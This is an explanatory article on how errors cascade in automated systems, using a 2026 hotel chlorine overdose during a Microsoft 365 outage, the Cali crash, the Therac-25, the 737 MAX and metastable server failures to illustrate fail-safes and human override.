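# How Errors Cascade in Automated Systems, and How Fail-Safes and Human Override Stop Them

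## What an error cascade in an automated system is

An error cascade is a sequence in which one error causes further errors or failures, until the harm far exceeds what the first error could have done alone. Cascades happened before computers, but automation speeds them up. A machine acts on a wrong reading just as it would on a right one, and it often passes the result directly to another machine, so people tend to find out late. The two broad kinds of defence are fail-safes, which move a system to a harmless condition when part of it breaks, and human override, which lets a person stop, reverse or replace what a machine is doing.

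A small accident at a German hotel shows most parts of an error cascade. On Friday 13 November 2026, the automatic dosing system at the Hotel Ling Bao, which belongs to the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl, near Cologne, put too much chlorine into the hotel pool. Monitoring equipment detected the excess and generated warning e-mails, but staff never received them because a Microsoft outage had taken down Outlook. EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026) attributes this explanation to Phantasialand, which gave it to the regional broadcaster WDR. Sharma's *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault* (2026) reports that nobody knew anything was wrong until guests in the pool area had trouble breathing. Around 40 emergency responders came, assessed 15 people, most of them for irritated airways, and took four to hospital,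 where one stayed for observation.

The most telling detail is in Marschner (2026), in *15 Verletzte nach Microsoft-Störung im Phantasialand*: the system reported abnormal chlorine levels by e-mail only.

Some of the coverage confused the causes. *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a gas leak "as a direct result of the outage", though it also notes that no Microsoft service controlled the dosing. The outage removed a warning but did not put chlorine in the water. Whether the warning would have spared the guests depends on how soon somebody would have opened the e-mail, and the press accounts don't provide enough information to judge that. The operator also has an obvious interest in blaming Microsoft, but the outage was real and worldwide, and nothing in the accounts contradicts the hotel's version.

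### The control loop

Chlorine in a pool gets used up as it reacts with whatever bathers bring into the water, so something has to keep adding it. A typical automatic system does this in a loop. A **sensor**, here a probe in the water, measures the chlorine concentration. A **controller** compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An **actuator**, here a pump or valve, makes the correction. This changes the **process**, the thing being controlled, which here is the pool water. The probe then measures the water again.

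The simplest rule for a controller is to dose in proportion to the shortfall:

dose rate = K × (set point − measured value)

K is a constant that determines how strongly the controller responds, and the dose rate is zero whenever the measured value is at or above the set point. The rule uses the measured concentration, not the true one. While the probe works, the two are nearly equal and the loop corrects small errors. If the probe sticks at a low value, the controller keeps dosing no matter how much chlorine the water already holds.

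In a hypothetical pool of 100 cubic metres, 100 grams of chlorine raises the concentration by 1 milligram per litre. If the set point is 0.5 milligrams per litre and the pump keeps adding 100 grams an hour after the water reaches that level, the water will hold ten times the intended amount after four and a half hours, ignoring what the bathers use up. A valve that fails to close or a mistyped set point would produce the same result even if the probe worked. The accounts of Brühl mention only a malfunction in the dosing system, so it is unclear which part of the loop failed.

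Two more parts are outside the loop. An **alarm** compares a measurement with fixed limits and signals when the value crosses one. A **supervisor**, the person responsible for the system, receives the signal and acts on it. Accounts differ on where the Brühl alarm came from. Marschner attributes the e-mails to the dosing system itself, while TechSpot's *Microsoft 365 outage led to chlorine gas leak at German hotel* (2026) describes a separate maintenance safety system in the sauna area. Either way, equipment on the premises had detected that the level was too high. After the dosing fault, the next failure was in the link between the alarm and the supervisor.

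An interlock is a device that physically or logically prevents an action unless set conditions hold. At the hotel, the same reading that triggered an e-mail could have opened a switch, wired in the plant room, that cut power to the dosing pump. This would not have depended on a mail server or on anyone reading a message. None of the accounts mentions such an interlock, and if the hotel had one, it did not prevent the overdose.

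### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers give these three words distinct meanings, though people use them interchangeably in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from the 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, which grew out of more than two decades of committee work on terminology.

A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can be present for years without causing any error. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error and active once it does. A defect that lies unnoticed until particular conditions bring it out is more commonly called a latent fault.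 Many errors never reach the outside of the system, because something overwrites the wrong number before anything uses it.

The definitions matter for cascades because faults, errors and failures form a chain. Laprie's slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, name each step: *activation* turns a fault into an error, *propagation* carries the error outwards until it becomes a failure, and *causation* turns that failure into a fault for whatever depended on the service. The sequence then begins again in the dependent system.

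Two such chains met in Brühl. One ran from the dosing equipment to the water. The other started at Microsoft with a software defect that dated from July and went undetected for more than three months, according to TechSpot. When conditions in November activated the defect, the mail service failed, which was an external fault for the hotel's alarm. According to Avizienis and colleagues, an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has an internal fault that lets it in, which they call a vulnerability. Many other organisations lost e-mail that day without anyone being exposed to chlorine. The hotel was vulnerable because e-mail was its alarm's only warning channel.

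The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault matters because an investigator has to judge where to stop tracing causes. Every fault has causes of its own, so the investigator can nearly always go back another step, from the dosing system to its maintenance, and from there to the maintenance budget. Where to stop depends partly on what the investigator can change. For example, the hotel can install a siren but has no control over Microsoft's software testing.

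### Latent errors and tight coupling

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason drew a related distinction between two kinds of human error. *Active errors* have effects that show almost at once, and are usually made by front-line workers such as pilots, drivers and control-room operators. *Latent errors* are decisions whose bad consequences can lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with something else to get past the system's defences. Designers, managers and maintenance planners make most of these, often years before the accident and far away from it. Reason uses "error" for something a person does, whereas Avizienis and colleagues use it for a state of a machine. The two literatures still use the word differently, so anyone reading both has to check which sense applies.

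Nobody at the poolside in Brühl seems to have committed an active error. No account describes staff ignoring a warning or pressing the wrong button. The latent error was the decision to send chlorine alarms only by e-mail. That decision would have looked sensible on an ordinary day, because e-mail is cheap, leaves a record and reaches a technician who is off the premises.

Whether a latent error causes an accident depends a good deal on how much time there is to correct it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave accident research the term *tight coupling* for systems whose parts affect each other so quickly and directly that there is little time or slack to intervene. In a tightly coupled plant, the steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and any buffer or substitute has to be in place beforehand because nobody can improvise one in the moment. A loosely coupled organisation,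 such as a university in Perrow's example, can postpone a step or do it another way. Perrow also argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, a claim that researchers still dispute.

The idea comes down to an inequality. Intervention works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Tight coupling shrinks the right-hand side. A swimming pool is fairly forgiving by that measure because a large body of water changes slowly, and on the invented figures above staff would have had hours. The trouble in Brühl was on the left-hand side, because with the mail down there was no upper limit on the time to notice. The problem was eventually detected when it affected the guests' breathing.

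Coupling also varies from link to link within a system. The water had slack, but the connection between the mail service and the alarm had none. When the e-mail stopped, the warning stopped too, and nothing replaced it. Whoever set up the alarm on the chlorine pump in Brühl probably hadn't thought much about Microsoft, and probably nobody at Microsoft had ever thought about the pump. Cascades often travel along connections like this one, which no drawing of the plant would show.

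### The supervisor's job

In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan uses "automation" for everything that computers and machines can do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people could do it directly. In what Sheridan calls *supervisory control*, a machine does the work while a person sets goals, watches and steps in. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a set of notes on Sheridan's work, traces this arrangement to the late 1950s, when computers began to take over tasks such as keeping a tank filled to a set level and the operator moved to monitoring. A hotel pool with a dosing system is a modern example.

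Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five roles: planning the task, teaching it to the machine (in practice, programming it or entering settings), monitoring, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. At the Ling Bao, monitoring had been reduced to waiting for an e-mail, so without one there was no cue to intervene.

"Automated" is therefore too coarse a word to describe a system with. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, any of which a designer can automate to a greater or lesser degree:

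1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. deciding what to do
4. acting

For routine dosing, the pool system handled all four functions. For an overdose, it measured the level and classified it as abnormal, then left people to decide and act. This design is common and often reasonable, since people can weigh circumstances that the designer didn't foresee. But it makes the handover from classifying to deciding critical, and the system at the Ling Bao made that handover by e-mail.

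Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the degree of automation in 1978, and the 2000 paper adopts it in slightly revised form. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2, 3 and 4, respectively, the machine lists the options, narrows them down, and recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the machine acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only when its program requires it. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

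A system that sends a message only when a value leaves the normal range is at level 9 of the scale. The weakness of this level is that when no message arrives, the supervisor cannot tell whether all is well or the message got lost. An hourly e-mail confirming a normal reading would have helped, because staff could have noticed when it stopped coming.

Critics object that a single ladder makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. The pool example supports them, since an automatic cut-off would have added automation without taking away any control the staff could have used that Friday. The four functions are more useful because they show where work passes from machine to person. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so automating three of the four functions changes the job of whoever still performs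 the fourth.

### Three questions for any accident

It helps to ask separately how the error entered, why it spread, and what could have stopped it. The answers usually involve different equipment and different people, and a good answer to one question can distract from the others.

Nobody has publicly described the fault in the dosing system at Brühl. Most of the headlines were about why the overdose reached the guests, and the reason is fairly clear if the operator's account is correct. Staff could have learned of the overdose only through a service that had failed for unrelated reasons.

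The third question has more than one answer. EconoTimes reports that Stephan Skrobisch, a cybersecurity architect whom WDR interviewed, pointed to an audible alarm. A siren by the pool does not depend on Microsoft, but someone who knows what it means has to be within earshot. A cut-off on the pump works without anyone present but needs a correct reading, which was evidently available in Brühl. If the designers had wired the cut-off to the same probe as the controller, and that probe had stuck at a low value, the cut-off would never have tripped and the pump would have kept running.

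## How one wrong input becomes a series of wrong actions

In a working control loop, each action changes the next measurement, and the controller stops acting when the measurement reaches the target. A stuck probe, as in the pool example, removes that feedback. The controller repeats the same command every cycle because that command is correct for the reading it receives.

The harm is then roughly the effect of one action multiplied by the number of times the machine performs it before something outside the loop intervenes. Such a series can start with a faulty sensor, a wrong instruction from a person, or a program that keeps using an old value after the operator has replaced it.

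### Cali, 1995: one letter, two beacons

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley between mountains as high as 14,000 feet when it hit one of them, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, published the official account, *Cali Accident Report*, in 1996.

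The aircraft's flight management computer steered along a route of named points that the pilots entered on a keyboard. When the captain set it to fly direct to Cali, it removed all the points in between from the display, including Tulua, the radio beacon where the approach began. A minute later the controller, who had no radar, offered a more direct approach to a different runway. The crew, who had departed Miami about two hours late, accepted, which left them little time to prepare.

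The new approach led past a beacon called Rozo, which the paper chart marked with the letter R. One of the pilots typed R into the computer. Colombia had assigned that letter to two beacons on the same frequency, Rozo and one in Bogotá called Romeo. The chart followed the government's naming, but the computer's database followed an industry standard that forbids duplicates, and the supplier had given the letter to Romeo because Bogotá is the larger city. To get Rozo, a pilot had to type all four letters of its name. Typing R brought up a list of twelve beacons, nearest first, with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing.

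The pilot chose the top entry, which Aeronautica Civil calls "a logical assumption". The aircraft turned left towards a beacon 132 miles east-northeast of Cali and flew roughly east for about a minute, still descending. The first officer asked where they were. The captain kept searching the computer for Tulua, which was already behind them. When the pilots realised they were off course, they turned right, back towards the runway, but by then a mountain was in the way. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended.

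The crew applied full power and pulled up but did not retract the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had raised to descend faster. According to an initial study, retracting them one second into the escape maneuver could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point where it struck the trees.

Aeronautica Civil names four crew failures as the probable causes and lists the naming mismatch and the vanishing route points only as contributing factors. That ranking is defensible, because the airline required pilots to verify the coordinates and get each other's approval before executing a course change, and this crew did neither. But the investigators also found that the pilots did not know the R on the chart and the R in the computer were different beacons, even though the same company had supplied the chart and the computer's data. The computer was working correctly when it steered the plane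 towards the wrong city.

### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987: an overdose that read as an underdose

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not examine AECL's development process first-hand.

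The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, because the equipment in the beam's path absorbed most of the energy. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in place for each mode. Patients were in danger if the machine fired the stronger beam while the turntable was in the wrong position.

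On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and pressed return until she was back at the bottom of the screen. She was quick because she had done this many times. Inside the computer, the following happened:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the program recorded that data entry was complete. It looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
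2. The program was supposed to watch for edits during that time. Because of a coding mistake, it stopped watching after the delay for the first magnet.
3. The operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, so the routine that controlled the beam never registered it.
4. A separate routine did read the new letter, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The beam and the turntable were now set for two different prescriptions, and the software did not check that they matched. The screen showed the corrected entry and the words "beam ready".

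The operator turned the beam on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 of 202 units delivered, so she pressed "P" (proceed), and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to leave. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), against a prescription of 180. He died five months later. Within three weeks of his treatment, the same sequence of keystrokes had fatally injured another patient at the same centre.

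The machine showed a low dose because the beam was so intense that it saturated the chambers measuring it. The overdose therefore looked like an underdose, and the obvious response was to give the rest. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July, the display had read "no dose" after the machine shut down, and the operator pressed "P" four times, with the same result each time. AECL later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Pressing the key was normal procedure. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all of which would have been harmless.

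An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error, but nobody was hurt because independent hardware circuits prevented the beam from turning on when the error occurred. AECL had left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. At the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived. The students triggered the error by editing the settings in unusual ways, and the only result was a blown fuse.

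Fixing the editing error would not have made the machine safe, because a different fault also caused an overdose. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. While waiting for the operator, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. Leveson and Turner conclude that finding and fixing individual bugs is the wrong way to make such a system safe, since there will always be another one.

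### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: a correction that restarted the fault

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS activated in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, when the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold.

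The aircraft had two such sensors. According to Code7700, a website about flying, the aircraft's two flight control computers took turns, and each used only the sensor on its own side even though it had access to the other sensor's data.

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. That makes sense if the aircraft really is close to a stall. With a faulty sensor, it meant that each correction by the pilots was followed by another push. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by an amount *m* and the pilots take back an amount *p*. After *n* rounds, the stabiliser has moved by

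n × (m − p)

If the pilots undo every push completely, the total stays at zero. If they undo slightly less than the full push each time, the remainders add up, and the original design did not limit how many times this could repeat.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one from the start. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered the push, but MCAS pushed again about five seconds later. They extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and the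 aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After MCAS activated several times, the captain used the two cut-out switches, which disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser. He switched the motor back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it out again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew's maintenance report mentioned neither the switches nor the shaking column. Pilots' manuals and training at the time did not cover MCAS.

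On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. After the automatic system had pushed the nose down twice, the crew disabled it with the cut-out switches, as Boeing's procedure required. But the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, and AirlineRatings reports that the aircraft was flying too fast for them to trim it manually, so they switched the system back on. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up commands, then another automatic nose-down movement five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

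Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to break this loop. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing followed US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* says both crews discussed in the Indonesian report took about eight seconds. If the stabiliser moves steadily for 10 seconds, a pilot who reacts after three seconds has to undo 30 per cent of the movement, compared with 80 per cent after eight seconds. Boeing had also reasoned that pulling back on the column would be enough, but in a simulator test after the Lion Air crash, the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot had not countered.

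The assumption about pilots came from an unrealistically easy test. Boeing's engineers had moved the stabiliser in the simulator without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so their test pilots did not get the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude warnings. The accident crews faced all of these at once. The NTSB found that on all three flights the pilots' responses differed from what Boeing had assumed, though it did not analyse whether the pilots should have done better. The captain's crew on the earlier Lion Air flight solved the problem, but that does not show that every crew would do so in three seconds.

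### Three changes to MCAS

Boeing's redesign is meant to interrupt the sequence at several points. Dan Elwell of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, described two of the changes to Congress (Air101, 2019).

MCAS now takes readings from both sensors and cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This keeps a bad reading from causing the first wrong command. The differences on the three flights were about 20, 20 and 59 degrees, so this change alone should have kept MCAS inactive on all of them. Code7700 notes that older systems for pushing the nose down in a stall have long compared two sensors and stopped pushing when they disagree. The comparison would still miss a sensor that reads 4 degrees too high, or two sensors that are wrong by a similar amount.

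In those cases, MCAS can operate only once unless the original problem has been "completely resolved", in Elwell's words. In the formula above, *n* can no longer exceed one while the fault lasts, so the pilots' correction stays in place.

Boeing also restricted how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. This limits *m* and prevents a wrong command from leading to loss of control. Pilots no longer have to identify the fault within seconds, or know that MCAS exists, to keep the aircraft level.

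### Four design rules and what they cost

**A program can check whether its input is plausible.** It can reject a value outside the possible range, or one that changes faster than the real quantity could. No airliner climbs away from a runway at an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, so even a simple range check would have caught the Ethiopian reading. The Lion Air error is harder to catch, because the sensor read 20 degrees too high, and an aircraft that really is stalling could produce the same reading.

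A strict check also rejects true readings that are unusual, and protective systems exist mainly for unusual situations. The Therac-25 had a version of this problem. Its software shut off the beam only after three consecutive high readings, presumably to keep stray spikes from interrupting treatment. Those three readings took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a massive overdose. AECL changed the software to shut off the beam after a single high reading. A false alarm will now stop a treatment unnecessarily, but this does little harm because the machine can stop safely.

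Automated systems can catch errors by comparing independent sources. After the Hamilton accident in 1985, a consultant recommended a separate sensor for the position of the Therac-25's turntable, and the revised machine had one. In aviation, the Cali crash led to a requirement for terrain awareness systems, according to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*. These systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so they can warn the crew even when the computer is following its programmed route perfectly.

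A system with two sensors can detect that their readings disagree, but it cannot determine which one is correct. When this happens, the new MCAS shuts itself off, which leaves the pilots without the function it was added to provide. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, but it would add equipment to buy and maintain, and identical sensors can still fail together.

An automatic function needs a cap on its total effect, measured in units of harm. In November 1985, Canadian regulators told AECL to make the Therac-25 end a treatment after a dose-rate malfunction, without letting the operator proceed. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press "P" to proceed from five to three. Four months later in Tyler, the overdose was around a hundred times the prescription, so a limit of three attempts gave no protection. The eventual fix included a hardware circuit that shut off the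 beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

A cap also limits the system when the input is correct. If an aircraft really is approaching a stall, a capped MCAS gives less help, and after one activation it may give none. Designers have to weigh this risk against the risk of too much action on a false reading. For MCAS, too much action is fairly clearly worse, since pilots can lower the nose themselves.

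Displays should show operators how the machine interpreted their input. The Therac-25 screen showed the operator's correct entry but gave no sign that the beam was set for something else. The computer at Cali did provide a cue. When investigators entered R in a simulator, a dashed white line appeared on the map before anyone confirmed the change, pointing east-northeast off the edge of the screen. In their hurry, the crew missed this line or did not look. Text reading "Romeo, Bogotá, 132 miles" might have been harder to miss, though no one has tested that under this crew's workload.

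Extra information draws attention away from everything else on the panel. The 737 MAX crews had many warnings but no clear indication of which to deal with first, and NTSB (2019) recommended systems that show pilots the most urgent action. Confirmation also takes time, which people will try to save. Early users of the Therac-25 complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy the existing values by pressing return. This shortcut made it possible to finish an edit in under eight seconds.

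## How overload spreads a failure from one part to the next

The accidents at Cali and Tyler each involved one machine acting on one bad input. A failure can also pass between machines that are all reading their inputs correctly. When one part of a system stops, other parts take over its work, and if they don't have the capacity, they stop too. Microsoft's e-mail service went down this way in November 2026, which silenced the pool alarm in Brühl.

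Large online services run on many interchangeable servers. A program called a load balancer divides requests among them and sends each one a small test request, called a health check, every few seconds. If a server doesn't answer, the load balancer sends that server's share of the work to the others, a process engineers call *failover*. When one of 100 servers breaks, each of the other 99 gets about 1 per cent more work, and users notice nothing.

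### When each lost server overloads the next

Suppose that *n* servers share a load *L* equally, and that a server freezes if its own load goes above a limit *m*. Nothing goes wrong while *L / n* stays at or below *m*. If one server drops out, each of the others has to carry *L / (n − 1)*, so the loss starts a cascade if

L / (n − 1) > m

Each further loss reduces *n* while *L* stays the same, so once the condition is met, it remains met. The cascade continues until something removes load or brings servers back.

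A hypothetical service has 100 servers, each with a capacity of 1 unit of load, and a software defect makes any server freeze above 95 per cent of its capacity. The servers normally carry 75 units in total, so each runs at 75 per cent. If 14 servers are out for maintenance, the other 86 run at 87 per cent. If 10 extra units arrive from another system while all 100 servers are working, they run at 85 per cent. Either event is safe alone, but if both happen at once, 86 servers have to carry 85 units, which is almost 99 per cent each, and they freeze. The service would need 90 working servers to stay under the limit.

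The cascade gets harder to stop the longer it runs:

| Servers still working | Load on each, as a share of its capacity | Share of all load to turn away to get back to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 99% | 4% |
| 80 | 106% | 11% |
| 60 | 142% | 33% |
| 40 | 213% | 55% |
| 20 | 425% | 78% |

At the start, the operators could save the service by refusing about one request in 25, but with 20 servers left, they would have to refuse nearly four in five.

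The example depends on the defect that makes servers freeze. Without it, 86 servers could carry 85 units, just under their capacity of 86, though probably slowly. The example also shows why a load reading below the limit can be misleading. With 81 units on 86 servers, each runs at 94 per cent, but losing a single server pushes the rest above 95 per cent. Power grid operators guard against this with the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component.

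### Retries and metastable failure

In the example, the load stays constant while servers fail. In most real services it grows, because programs repeat requests that go unanswered. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate the effect with a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700:

1. Some background task temporarily reduces the capacity to 600. Requests now arrive faster than the service can answer them, so a queue builds up.
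2. The wait grows longer than the clients (the programs sending the requests) allow for. They send their requests again, and the load doubles to 1,400.
3. The background task ends and the capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 1,400, so the overload continues.

During the third step, the servers run at full capacity, but they use much of it to answer requests whose senders have already stopped waiting and tried again.

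In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for an outage that keeps itself going after its trigger has gone. From a decade of experience with very large systems, they found that such failures can happen without any broken hardware, wrong setting or software bug. The root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable, such as retrying, which rescues many requests that a passing glitch would otherwise have lost. Service recovers from an ordinary overload when the extra load disappears, but a metastable system stays degraded after the shock has ended, as Haeberlen (2025) explains in *Modeling Metastability*.

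A rough condition tells whether a service can get stuck in this way. If clients send each request up to *a* times in total, the load can reach *a × L*. The service is sure to recover unaided only if

a × L < capacity

In the example from Huang and colleagues, *a* is 2, so the service is safe with up to 500 requests per second. Between 500 and 1,000, it normally runs well, but a brief disturbance can bring it down for good. Bronson and colleagues call this state vulnerable. Many operators accept the risk to avoid paying for servers that sit idle half the time.

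The multiplier can be much larger than 2 when services depend on other services. Layers of systems with their own timeouts and retries can produce cascading delays and failures, according to a column in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. If three services in a chain each make up to three attempts, one user click can lead to 27 requests to the service at the bottom.

It is hard to say how common these failures are. Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports from organisations of many sizes and found 22 cases at 11 organisations, according to the Metadata blog post *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. These cases are not a representative sample, because companies choose which outages to write about and how much to reveal. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), four of the 15 major outages over a decade were of this type. The AWS figure is more informative because it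 gives a proportion, but it is based on only 15 outages.

The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) thinks the 2021 paper is important but overstates how new the problem is, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about failures like these. Software engineers still lack a dependable way to find them in advance, and Bronson and colleagues describe protection against *unknown* metastable failures as an open problem. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) have since combined queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. They demonstrate the method on an example much simpler than the systems whose failures make the news.

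### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations, pass through gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft updated Windows on these servers to fix an earlier problem. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread worldwide over several weeks without any visible problems.

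The update contained a latent fault involving a lock, which lets only one process at a time use a shared resource. When many processes need the same lock, they have to wait for each other. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that this waiting could use up a server's processing power and memory, and was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, so the update passed.

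Two changes then brought the gateway closer to its limit. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, automatically switched from a separate gateway system to the one that Exchange used. Isolated servers in some regions began to fail during this period. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report blamed this on "an unrelated issue from the previous day", but Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance. The difference matters because maintenance, unlike a breakdown, can be postponed when the load is high.

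The last condition was the daily peak in North American traffic. Microsoft says in its final report that this combination was within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect. That is plausible, since the example service above would also have coped if its servers had not frozen. But Microsoft has a reason to present its safety margin as adequate, and outsiders don't have the load figures to check.

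The outage has two reported start times. Microsoft puts the start at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report. Its engineers received a high-priority alert at about that time. Kentik, a company that measures internet traffic, puts the start at 17:35 UTC, when traffic to Exchange collapsed. Its parent company, Infoblox, published the measurements in *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026). Both times are probably right. Microsoft could see the first failing servers from inside, while Kentik, which uses data from broadband providers, saw the outage only once it had a large effect on traffic.

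Kentik recorded the first falls in traffic in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34. Most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes, and by 17:52 the failure had reached London, Brazil and India. Of the 32 locations that went offline, half had lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes. After an hour, Exchange traffic worldwide was down 84 per cent. This is consistent with Microsoft's report that more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding in under two hours.

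Failover spread the failure. When a server froze and failed its health checks, the load balancing system sent its traffic to working servers, where the extra load made the same lock problem more likely. Microsoft had divided its network into partitions, or bulkheads, to confine a failure to one region, but these "did not stop the cascading failure". The preliminary report attributed this to "a separate issue" but did not identify it.

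Microsoft's engineers also had to find out why the servers were overloaded. The load on each server is *L / n*, the total load divided by the number of servers, so it rises if traffic grows or if servers drop out. By about 19:20 UTC, three hours after the start by Microsoft's timeline, the engineers had ruled out total traffic as the cause. The remaining servers were overloaded because too many others were missing. By 22:00 UTC, the engineers had tried restarting servers, bypassing suspect components and changing settings on some machines, but none of this had worked.

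Teams and the file-storage services SharePoint and OneDrive could move to other network paths. Some of their features still failed, but Kentik's data shows that their traffic kept to its normal daily pattern. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft said it could not switch Exchange, its e-mail service, to another gateway "for scale reasons". E-mail traffic therefore had to stay on the gateway it normally used, even though the Teams traffic that had helped to overload that gateway could move elsewhere.

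Meanwhile, Outlook programs and phones kept trying to connect. Within an hour, responses from Microsoft had fallen to about 73 per cent below the expected level for that time of day, and connection attempts rose to as much as 68 per cent above their own expected level. These figures count connections, not the work each one caused, so they don't show how much the retries added to the servers' load.

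### Why the recovery took until the next day

The retries made it hard to restart anything. Servers coming back online "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic", as Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote, and froze again. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery tools for a failure this broad. Its usual ways of undoing a change didn't help either, because they work quickly only on recent changes and this one was several months old.

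Microsoft's explanation also changed. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects the company's public statements, including one in which it blamed an earlier "network capacity upgrade" and a recent network change. The report that identified the July fix as the cause came out on 15 November, after the service was working again.

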